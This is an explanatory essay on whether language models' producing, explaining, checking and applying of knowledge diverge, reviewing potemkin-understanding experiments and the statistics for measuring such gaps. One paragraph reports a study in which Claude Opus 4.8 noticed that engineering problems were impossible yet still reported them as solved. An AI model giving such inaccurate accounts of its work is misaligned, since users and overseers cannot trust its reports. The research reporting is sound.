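# Do scale and reasoning training close the gaps between what language models produce and what they understand?

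## What do producing, explaining, checking and applying knowledge mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The same program can answer an exam question, define a term, mark somebody else's answer and carry out a task in several steps. In people, success at one of these is usually good evidence of ability at the others. A student who can define a sonnet, for example, can usually recognize one. For several years researchers have collected cases in which language models do one of these things well but fail at a related one, and they disagree about whether such cases will disappear as models improve.

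In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third, and the second with the fourth. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to explain the scheme, and it did so clearly and correctly. They then gave it a four-line verse with the last word of the third line missing and asked for a word that would make the verse ABAB. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o supplied "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

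Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers, though each is ordinary on its own. That may be a little strong, since people do write bad rhymes and notice afterwards. The model may also have matched the wrong pair of lines, because "soft" half-rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines, but this is a guess. Still, the model could state the rule and recognize that its word broke it, and neither ability led it to a correct word.

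### Four abilities

The rhyme example uses four abilities. Generation is producing an answer, an example, a proof or a program without being given a candidate. Explanation is stating a definition, a rule or a reason in words. Verification, which some papers call validation, is judging whether a given answer is correct. Application is using a rule or a fact in a concrete case, including when taking actions. A gap is a difference between two of these abilities on the same piece of knowledge. A model that defines the haiku well but multiplies badly has no gap in this sense, because haiku and multiplication are different pieces of knowledge.

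Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the capital of France to separate generation from verification. "What is the capital of France?" tests generation, and the model fails if it answers "London". "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests verification. The model can fail at verification by rejecting Paris or by accepting London, and a tester has to ask about both right and wrong answers, because a model that agreed with everything would otherwise get full marks. Application would be telling a traveller who has lost her passport in Lyon which city to try for her embassy. There is little to explain, because the fact doesn't follow from a general rule.

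The haiku has such a rule (three lines of five, seven and five syllables), so it can illustrate all four abilities. A model can state the rule, write a haiku on a given subject, judge someone else's poem, and fill in a half-hidden haiku so that it follows the rule. Judging a poem counts as checking when a tester compares it with writing one, and as applying knowledge when the tester compares it with defining the form. Mancoridis and colleagues make the second comparison, so they treat classifying, writing and editing examples as uses of a concept that the model has already defined.

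How hard it is to verify an answer depends on the wrong answers it is compared with. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 pick the right summary of a news article from a list. It chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were far off the topic, but 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. A claim that a model "can check" something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the wrong answers the model had to reject.

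It can also be unclear what counts as generation. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared fourteen models as speakers, who must say something appropriate, and as listeners, who must judge whether a remark is appropriate. One of its examples is the question "How old is the current king of France?". A listener can easily see that "There is no king of France" is a good reply, but a speaker must spot the false assumption and decide to challenge it. Many of the models did better as listeners. But in one of the three tasks, the speaker only chose between two words supplied in the prompt, such as "the" and "a", which is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to writing freely. In the task on false assumptions, which covered only three models, the listener's prompt stated the assumption that the speaker had to detect unaided, and this hint may explain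 some of the listeners' advantage.

When applying knowledge, a model may state the relevant point and then proceed as if it had not. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes tests on pairs of problems that differ in one datum or premise, which makes one problem sound and the other flawed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 named the flaw in eight of the cases it got wrong. In five of those eight, it still returned numbers for a state that cannot exist, such as the moment remaining in a structure after a load that would already have made it collapse.

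### Gaps in both directions

Checking is often easier than producing. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to fill in but almost none to check. Similarly, a website may take engineers years to build, but any visitor can see that it works. A sharper example from computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points and links that visits every point once and ends where it began. Checking a proposed route only requires following it, but finding one may take a great many attempts.

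In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to tell correct routes of this kind from incorrect ones but still could not produce a correct one. The models scored each route by how likely they were to write it. A model can therefore score the correct route higher even when both routes are so unlikely that it would never write either.

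Similarly, Davidson and colleagues note that verifying a fact usually means choosing between "true" and "false", whereas generating one means choosing a sequence of words from the full vocabulary, and the model can go wrong at each step.

Language models can also do better than people at producing answers but worse at checking answers. West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen language datasets, both on writing responses and on choosing the right response from a list. They compared the models' choices with those of paid workers, and the models' written responses with the datasets' existing human-written reference answers, which the workers judged for correctness. On ten of the datasets, at least one model scored higher than the reference answers on writing and lower than the workers on choosing; on seven, both models did. GPT-4 also wrote a convincing story about three friends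 who build a house and spend years sketching designs for it, but when questioned about the story, it answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to because they make different comparisons. Davidson and colleagues compared a model's checking with its own producing, while West and colleagues asked whether a model understands as much as a person who writes equally well. A model can check better than it produces and still check worse than that person. Part of the human baseline is also untested, because West and colleagues assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

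Wei also gives examples where checking is harder than producing. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, while finding out whether it is good for people would take years. In these examples, though, the easy step is proposing something that need not be right. Writing an essay in which every statement is true is no easier than checking one.

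*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes mismatches in both directions for the same model on the same set of problems. In some cases, the model solved a mathematics problem but failed to find the first wrong step in another solution to it. In others, it failed to solve the problem but judged a solution correctly. Some of these mismatches result from how the answers were marked. In one case of the first kind, the model's criticism was sound but did not point to the exact step in the answer key. Two cases of the second kind involved solutions without errors, which a model inclined to approve solutions would also have passed.

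### Facts, computations and taste

Davidson and colleagues object that researchers use "the gap between generation and verification" to mean several different things, and they distinguish three classes of gap.

The factual class is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone cannot remember a name but can pick it from a list. Testers can mark both abilities objectively and can, in principle, trace both to particular sentences in the training data. The computational class covers problems like the Hamiltonian cycle. Davidson and colleagues write that for many such problems solving is "provably" harder than checking, but for the best-known ones this is a widely held belief that rests on the unproved conjecture that the complexity classes P and NP differ. Testers can also mark these problems objectively, but the ability to solve them seems to draw on many scattered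 training documents, so nobody can say which ones a model learned it from. The aesthetic class concerns quality. Readers can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. There is no agreed measure of quality, and the sources of this ability in the training data are presumably even more scattered.

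The classes matter for any claim about progress because a gap might close in one class and stay open in another. But the taxonomy covers only producing and checking, and GPT-4o's trouble with "soft" is partly a gap between explaining and applying.

### How training shapes a model

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text in an enormous body of text. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power used.

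After pretraining, a model holds a lot of knowledge but is awkward to question. *Instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples or human preferences, makes it follow requests. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that the public cared little about GPT-3 but a great deal about ChatGPT, a fine-tuned version of it. Instruction tuning could therefore narrow a gap by making the model's existing knowledge easier to access, without teaching it anything new about the subject.

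*Reasoning training*, which came later, has the model write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The intermediate text is called the chain of thought. Reasoning effort is a setting that a user or developer chooses after training to control how much of this text the model writes. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and many of the cheaper models on sale are made this way.

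An old model and a new one usually differ in several of these ways. If a gap is smaller in the new model, the cause may be scale, different training text, reasoning training, or a longer chain of thought during the test.

### Will the gaps vanish or persist?

One view is that the gaps are symptoms of weak models. If so, they should be widest in small models and on thinly documented subjects, and they should narrow as models and their training data grow, even for abilities that no developer singled out for training. Davidson and colleagues come close to this view. When they taught models invented facts, a gap between recognising and stating a fact opened when the models had seen it only a few times, and tended to close with more exposure. They do not regard the gap as a fundamental limit of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The potemkin data also offer a hint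 of support. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, an online critique, points out that the reasoning models Mancoridis and colleagues tested rejected their own examples less often than comparable models without reasoning training.

A rival view is that the gaps come from how developers train models. West and colleagues argue that training directly rewards a model for reproducing what experts write, so it can become fluent without first understanding, whereas people nearly always need basic understanding before they can produce expert work. Mancoridis and colleagues add that people misunderstand in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs five, eight, five will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a short exam will reveal the mistake. They conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea, so a model's good exam result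 is much weaker evidence of understanding. If this view is right, newer models will score higher at everything, but the gaps between their abilities will remain except where some stage of training happens to reward the weaker ability.

Reasoning training is a useful test because it rewards some abilities and not others. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects solvable problems with fast, objective and finely graded checks to fall within a few years, leaving a "jagged edge" where models are much stronger on checkable tasks than elsewhere. Both camps can therefore expect producing to catch up with checking on computational problems, but they disagree about facts and matters of taste. If the gaps are only weakness, gains should spread to these areas; if the gaps come from training, gains should stay mostly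 on the rewarded tasks. Early evidence on facts does not clearly favour either side. In Davidson and colleagues' tests of recent commercial models, more reasoning effort did not close the gap and distillation widened it, but reasoning effort at the time of use is different from reasoning training.

The second expectation also combines a claim about the cause of the gaps with one about their future, and either can be true without the other. Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of data and training methods, and therefore think it can be fixed. Because developers often change their methods, evidence that a gap comes from training is weak evidence that it will last.

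Closing a gap also doesn't have to mean bringing it to zero, because people have gaps too. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding typically came before speech. According to the critique of the potemkin work, students pass exams by memorising definitions they cannot apply. The size of the gap a competent adult would show on the same tests is mostly unknown. Mancoridis and colleagues ran no human comparison, though many take their results as the clearest sign of a defect peculiar to machines.

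## How can one tell whether a gap has closed when every score is rising?

Whether a gap has closed depends on the measure, and researchers use at least four. Suppose an older model checks answers correctly 90% of the time and produces them correctly 60% of the time, and its successor scores 98% and 92%. The gap in accuracy has fallen from 30 percentage points to 6, but the ratio of error rates hasn't changed. Both models make four times as many errors when producing answers as when checking them (40% against 10% for the older model, 8% against 2% for the newer one).

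### Equal averages, different items

The simplest measure is a difference of averages. If a model succeeds on a share *g* of items when it generates and a share *v* when it verifies, the gap is *v* − *g*. It is easy to compute, even when the two abilities are tested on different items. But because it doesn't compare results item by item, it can miss a gap completely.

Take 100 concepts, of which a model explains 70 correctly and applies 70 correctly, but does both for only 55.

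| | Applies it correctly | Misapplies it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains it correctly | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Explains it wrongly | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The difference of averages is zero, yet the model misapplies 15 of the 70 concepts it can explain, a conditional error rate of 21%. If *e* is the share of concepts the model explains and *b* the share it both explains and applies correctly, the conditional error rate is 1 − *b*/*e*. The potemkin rate is a measure of this kind.

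In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) worked out how much two models with the same average score can differ in which questions they get right. They compared models on the same questions before and after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters at lower precision. The same arithmetic applies to two abilities of one model. If both scores equal *a*, the share of items right on both can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to *a*. With both scores at 70%, the conditional error rate could be anything from 0 to 43%, but with both at 95%, it cannot exceed about 5%. The conditional error rate therefore falls as scores rise, even if the two abilities are no better connected than before.

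It therefore helps to know how often the model misapplies concepts that it *cannot* explain. In the table, it misapplies 15 of those 30 concepts, or 50%, against 21% of the concepts it can explain. If the two abilities were unrelated, both figures would be about 30%, so a correct explanation is some evidence that the model can apply the concept. But good models give few wrong explanations, which leaves little data for this comparison. Of the 224 definitions that Mancoridis and colleagues collected from seven models, 94.2% were correct, so only about thirteen were wrong.

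### Agreement that accuracy produces by itself

The consistency rate is the share of cases in which a model's verdict on its own answer matches what it was asked to produce. It is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, but a model can get a perfect score on the naive version by calling every answer correct.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, closed the loophole by randomizing which verdict counted as consistent. On some tasks, they randomly asked the model for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, so the consistent verdict was sometimes "true" and sometimes "false". On others, they showed the model its answer beside an alternative, in shuffled order. A model that always gives the same verdict then scores 50%.

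A score above 50% still does not show that producing and checking draw on the same knowledge. Say that the model produces what it was asked for with probability *g* and judges a candidate correctly with probability *v*. Its verdict will match the request when both steps succeed, and also when both fail, as when it writes a wrong answer by mistake and then approves it. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected consistency is

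*gv* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *v*).

If a model's checking is independent of its producing, the two will agree 68% of the time when both are 80% accurate and 90.5% of the time when both are 95% accurate. Consistency rises by 22.5 points only because accuracy rose. The incoherence score of Mancoridis and colleagues, which is twice the rate of disagreement, would fall from 0.64 to 0.19 for the same reason.

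The baseline appears in work on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to ask whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. They then measured agreement beyond the baseline with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from studies of human raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 0 when the errors are independent, 1 when the two agree on every item and negative when they agree less than chance would predict. In the table above, observed agreement is 0.70 and expected agreement is 0.58, so kappa is 0.29. Suppose consistency rises from 0.76 in a model with both accuracies at 0.80 to 0.92 in a newer model with both at 0.95. Kappa falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A user would be right to prefer the newer model because it contradicts itself far less, but that improvement comes from its higher accuracy.

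*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), also on vision models, makes the same point that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy". The method can also compare a single model with itself. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats each language a model answers in as a separate rater, and uses a relative of Cohen's kappa to see whether the model solves the same problems in every language.

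Agreement beyond the baseline is necessary but not sufficient for a claim of shared understanding. Geirhos and colleagues say that two systems using the same strategy should make similar errors, but that similar errors do not prove a shared strategy. Two unconnected abilities may both fail on the same items because those items are harder. A kappa near zero is therefore better evidence against shared understanding than a high kappa is for it. Agreement also does not imply correctness, since a model that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia may write "Sydney" and then approve that answer.

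The formula also assumes that there is only one way to be wrong, but two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question may differ. Ignoring the options overstates how often errors coincide, so *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusts the baseline for the number of options.

### Verifying when most candidates are wrong

Verification scores need a separate correction for the share of candidate answers that are correct. If only 13% are correct, a model that rejects every answer scores 87% without checking any of them.

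Davidson and colleagues subtract what such a strategy would earn. Let α be the probability that a candidate is wrong, *A* the rate at which the model accepts correct candidates and *R* the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. Then

*U*<sub>V</sub> = (1 − α)*A* + α*R*,

*U*<sub>V</sub>′ = *U*<sub>V</sub> − max(α, 1 − α).

For the model that rejects everything, α is 0.87, *A* is 0 and *R* is 1, so the corrected utility *U*<sub>V</sub>′ is 0. Its balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of *A* and *R*, is 50%, the same as guessing.

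*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. It describes two automated judges that looked for policy violations among 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). A judge that never flagged anything would have scored 0.917 on plain accuracy, higher than either.

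By the same arithmetic, both judges would have a negative *U*<sub>V</sub>′ on this set, even though both clearly distinguish violations from harmless responses. *U*<sub>V</sub>′ measures whether the verifier beats a blanket rule on the mix of answers the user actually meets, while balanced accuracy measures whether the model can tell right from wrong, whatever the mix. The maximum *U*<sub>V</sub>′ also depends on the mix, because a perfect verifier scores 0.50 when half the candidates are wrong and only 0.13 when 87% are. Two values of it are therefore comparable only at the same α. Davidson and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their tests, which makes *U*<sub>V</sub>′ equal to balanced accuracy minus one half.

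When a model judges its own answers, the mix of right and wrong answers changes as the model gets better at solving problems. A model that solves 60% of problems and approves everything it writes will be right in 60% of its verdicts. If its successor solves 90% and also approves everything, 90% of its verdicts will be right, though it is no better at checking. To compare model generations, a tester should give each the same candidates and report *A* and *R* separately, since a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

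Collot and colleagues also object to using kappa to choose judges. They see no reason to correct for chance agreement when the right answers are known, and kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare. Balanced accuracy is better for scoring judges against an answer key. Kappa is still useful for testing whether two abilities fail on the same items, but the warning about rare classes applies there too, because a very accurate model makes few errors.

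### Guessing and ceilings

Guessing gives 50% errors on a two-option question and nearly 100% on a free-form one. Dividing a model's error rate by the error rate from guessing puts both kinds of question on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. For two-option questions, this doubles the error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues make this adjustment for their classification task but not for generation and editing, so a potemkin rate of 0.40 means 20% wrong answers in classification and 40% in generation. The rescaled rate is better for judging how much a model knows, and the raw rate is better for judging how often it will fail.

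Lucky guesses also distort conditional error rates. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest. It will get about 80 right, a quarter of them by luck. If a tester then asks the model to explain its correct answers, failures on the lucky ones will look like a gap. Conditioning on the ability that is hard to fake by guessing, usually the one that needs a written answer, is safer.

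Models also vary from one run to the next. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) measures this by giving 19 models the same input in blocks of five trials and counting the distinct words they choose. Repeating a test also gives a baseline for judging gaps between abilities. If a model has a 0.8 chance of getting each item right, independently on each run, it will fail about 20% of the items on the second run that it got right on the first. Two runs of the same test therefore show a conditional error rate of about 20%, and a gap between two abilities is interesting only if it is larger than this baseline.

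Ceilings are harder to correct for, because the correction depends on the scale. In the example that opened this section, the gap between producing and checking shrank from 30 points to 6, but producing still had 4 times the error rate of checking. The ratio of the odds of success in checking to those in producing fell from 6 to about 4.3. On these three scales, the gap nearly closed, stayed the same and narrowed somewhat, respectively. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) uses grammatical accuracies that saturate near 1. Replacing accuracy with the logarithm of the error rate improved its predictions of translation quality, raising the variance explained for one model from 0.250 to 0.339. The paper attributes this gain to the removal of a ceiling effect and does not take it as evidence that the logarithm is the true form of the relationship, which seems suitably cautious.

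A more convincing remedy is to remove the saturated results and repeat the analysis. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that a quarter of its combinations of model and language scored above 90%, so it re-estimated the effect of model size using only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English. These models still ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The estimate shrank from −0.265 to −0.188 but remained well below zero. The paper attributes roughly a quarter to a third of the original effect to the ceiling.

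When scores are near perfect, there may be too few errors left for any statistic to be reliable. Geirhos and colleagues require accuracy that is neither perfect nor at chance, and they simulated 100,000 experiments with independent observers to see how far kappa strays from zero by luck. With 100 items and 95% accuracy on both abilities, there are five failures for each. If no failures are shared, kappa is −0.05. One shared failure makes it 0.16, and two make it 0.37, so a single question can change the conclusion.

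*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats a test as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and scores have reached a ceiling in practice. A gap that vanishes on a saturated test may well reappear on a harder one.

### Leaked items and unreliable graders

If test questions have leaked into the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. A leaked question usually comes with its answer, so training on it may help a model produce that answer without improving its judgement of other candidate answers. The gap would then close only on the leaked items. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects on saturation. Leakage could explain an effect of age, but so could models improving since the benchmark appeared.

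Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their test poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. This helps ensure that the models they tested had not seen those poems in training, but the dataset is now public, so later models may have trained on it. A fair comparison of generations needs to test old and new models on the same items, all newer than the newest model.

A fact invented for the test cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. Davidson and colleagues trained their models on paraphrased statements of such facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, but never on the question formats used in the tests. They therefore knew how often each fact had appeared in a model's training data, which outsiders can rarely know about a commercial model. This setup is less realistic, because real facts reach a model in messier and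 less direct sentences.

Graders make mistakes too, particularly when the grader is another language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. This grader would give a model with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%, shrinking the real difference of 40 points to 24. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule that a grader multiplies every true difference by *J*, the sum of its rates of passing right answers and failing wrong ones, minus 1. Here *J* is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6.

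Graders can also create false gaps. Suppose this grader marked a model's explanations and an answer key marked its multiple-choice verdicts. A model that was right half the time on both would appear 10 points better at explaining than at checking.

The rule assumes that a grader treats all models alike, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where it didn't. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The grader's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

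A standard correction recovers true accuracy from the raw score *p*:

(*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1),

where *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of right answers the grader passes and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers it fails. Applied with one set of error rates for both models, it made matters worse and put Gemma 33 points behind. A different method, with separate human-labelled samples for each model, got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises researchers to publish the grader's error rates for each model, and to weaken their claims when *J* is low or differs between models. The advice matters for claims of closure, because a newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot, and a grader that misses them will report progress.

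### Successive products and matched models

Measuring a change well doesn't identify its cause, because successive products usually differ in several ways at once. Comparing two such products helps users know what to expect from the new one, but it cannot show which difference narrowed the gap or whether the next model will narrow it further.

A matched comparison holds everything fixed but one factor. Davidson and colleagues come close to isolating scale by testing four open model families at two sizes each, such as Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters. A pattern that appears in all four families is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's methods. The match is imperfect because developers rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that both sizes in a family learned from the same text. Comparing levels of reasoning effort is cleaner because the model itself stays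 the same.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares models of different sizes within a family to isolate the effect of scale, and finds that the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 makes a smaller error than the 8-billion version. But it warns that a few models per family are too few to distinguish a robust effect of scale from incidental variation.

### A test for claims of closure

A claim that a gap has closed is worth accepting if the answer to each of the first five questions below is yes. The sixth applies only if the claim is also about what closed the gap.

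1. Did the same items test both abilities, with results reported item by item, so that a conditional error rate is available as well as a difference of averages?
2. Do the two abilities agree more often than their accuracies alone would produce?
3. Did the old and new models judge the same mix of right and wrong candidates, with separate scores for accepting and rejecting?
4. Does the narrowing survive on items hard enough that neither ability is near its ceiling?
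5. Are the items newer than the models' training data, and are the grader's error rates known for each model?
6. Do the models being compared differ only in the supposed cause, and does the result hold for more than one pair?

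## Do models that can define a concept use it correctly?

GPT-4o's failed rhyme comes from an experiment in which Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, and they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met given requirements or to alter an existing one. Mancoridis and colleagues call these failures potemkins, after the legendary Potemkin villages, which were painted fronts with nothing behind them.

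### Keystones

Mancoridis and colleagues argue formally that people do not fail in this way. They consider all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. They assume that people hold only a few of the incorrect interpretations. A keystone set is a minimal set of strings such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\* itself.

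Suppose people hold only the three views of the haiku in the first three rows below. Each entry shows whether someone with that view would accept a poem as a haiku.

| | 5-7-5 syllables, about taxes | 5-8-5 syllables, about taxes | 3-4-3 syllables, about autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | yes | no | no |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
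| Model that looks for words about nature | no | no | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only a person with the correct rule rejects it. The model also rejects it and so passes the exam, but it misjudges the other two poems, which are its potemkins. Formally, a model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with the correct one, *f*\*, on every string in a keystone set but differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

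An exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. If models also misunderstand them in other ways, a high score guarantees only that they will do well on similar questions.

The framework makes no allowance for slips. Strictly speaking, a poet who knows the rule for haiku but miscounts the syllables of one line has an interpretation other than *f*\*. The framework also depends on knowing how people misunderstand each concept, which nobody has catalogued. The experiments assume that a correct definition is a keystone, meaning that a person who misunderstood the concept couldn't give one. Mancoridis and colleagues write that potemkins are modes of understanding that people, "by construction", cannot exhibit, but this follows from how they define the term, not from evidence about real people. If someone defines the haiku correctly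 and then can't write one, the framework implies only that the definition was never a keystone. Whether the models' failures are peculiar to machines therefore depends on how often people fail in the same way.

### Classifying, writing and editing

The 32 concepts are 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (72 billion), and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each model defined every concept and then did three kinds of task.

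In the classification task, a model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. Each literary or game-theoretic concept had five true and five false examples, and economics PhD students wrote the games. For the biases, Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from the Reddit forum "r/AmIOverreacting" and asked the model whether each writer showed each of two biases.

In the generation task, a model wrote one example of each concept that met extra conditions. A literary prompt might require dialogue and the word "gravity". A game theory prompt might require a payoff table with a given number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. For the biases, a model had to write an example that showed two of them but not a third.

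In the editing task, a model filled in a missing part of a literary example, changed a game so that it became or stopped being an example of the concept, or wrote a line that would add a bias to a Reddit post or remove one. Software graded the games, and psychologists hired on Upwork graded the edits and examples of biases. Mancoridis and colleagues graded the definitions and the models' literary work themselves.

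Some of the mistakes are hard to excuse. One model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds. Another, asked to complete "Further ___" as an anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one), added "than before", which makes five syllables instead of three. Asked for a line showing the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on only because of what one has already invested), a model wrote that the speaker did not want to waste any more time arguing, which is nearly the opposite of the fallacy.

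The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 (standard error 0.02) for classification, 0.40 (0.03) for generation and 0.40 (0.02) for editing. A standard error estimates how much a rate might vary by chance if the test used different questions of the same kind. Only the classification rate is double the raw error rate.

These averages hide large differences between subjects. When writing examples of biases, no model failed more than 27% of the time, and Claude 3.5 never failed. On the Reddit posts, the same seven models gave wrong answers 31% to 41% of the time. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on every game they had to write, while Claude 3.5 failed on about a fifth. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects results on games.

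Only about thirteen of the definitions were wrong, so the potemkin rate is close to the plain error rate on the tasks. The evidence for a gap is just that the models did much better on the definitions than on the tasks.

### How hard should the tasks be?

If competent people also found the tasks much harder than the definitions, the results would be weak evidence about language models. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with an appendix of model mistakes that they think people who understood the concepts would not make. They chose these mistakes as illustrations, so the appendix doesn't show how typical the mistakes are.

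Some failures may have little to do with the concept. In the conference version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues say they graded written examples by checking whether each response met the prompt's conditions. Some game theory prompts required every number in the payoff table to be different, so a valid game with a repeated number could count as a failure to use the concept. Some literary prompts banned adjectives, and a person who knew what a paradox was might well fail to write one about gratitude under that rule.

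Real Reddit posts are a reasonable way to test whether a model can find a bias outside a textbook, though one critic mocked the choice of forum. But a post may not give enough information to settle whether it shows the bias. In one, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and avoids talking about herself, and the psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. The answer depends partly on whether his suspicions are justified, which a reader can't know. Three psychologists labelled each combination of post and bias, and the majority decided. Mancoridis and colleagues do not report how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, which would have been a useful human baseline and needed no new data.

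Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the objection that a definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. They ran a simulation in which a model had to define a concept and classify *k* examples correctly before they tested its understanding of the concept. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. According to the conference version, the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with no extra examples to 0.40 with four, which they describe as a modest increase.

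Ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, though. A model that classified each example correctly with a probability of 0.85, independently of the others, would meet it only about 20% of the time, and at 0.91 about 39% of the time. These figures are rough because real concepts differ in difficulty, but they suggest that a model could score 0.19 while getting most answers right. The rise from 0.19 to 0.40 also shows that a definition plus a few correct uses is better evidence than a definition alone.

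The models failed at generation and editing about 40% of the time. An online critic of the study objected that doubling the error rates inflates them, and halved all three columns of potemkin rates to undo it. But Mancoridis and colleagues state in the table's caption that they scaled only the classification values, and the standard errors confirm this. GPT-4o wrote one example for each of 32 concepts and had a potemkin rate of 0.38. The standard error should be about 0.09 if 0.38 is a raw error rate, and about 0.14 if it is a doubled 0.19. The published figure is 0.09. The critic was right to halve the classification rates and the two automatic measures described next, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled all of these.

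### Do models recognise their own examples?

A model could misuse a concept because it has a wrong but stable idea of it, or because its idea shifts from one request to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In separate requests, they showed each model its own texts and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of answers in which a model contradicted what it had been asked to write.

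GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, meaning they contradicted themselves almost a third of the time. The other seven models scored between 0.03 and 0.19, meaning they did so less than 10% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from these results that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from mistaken ideas.

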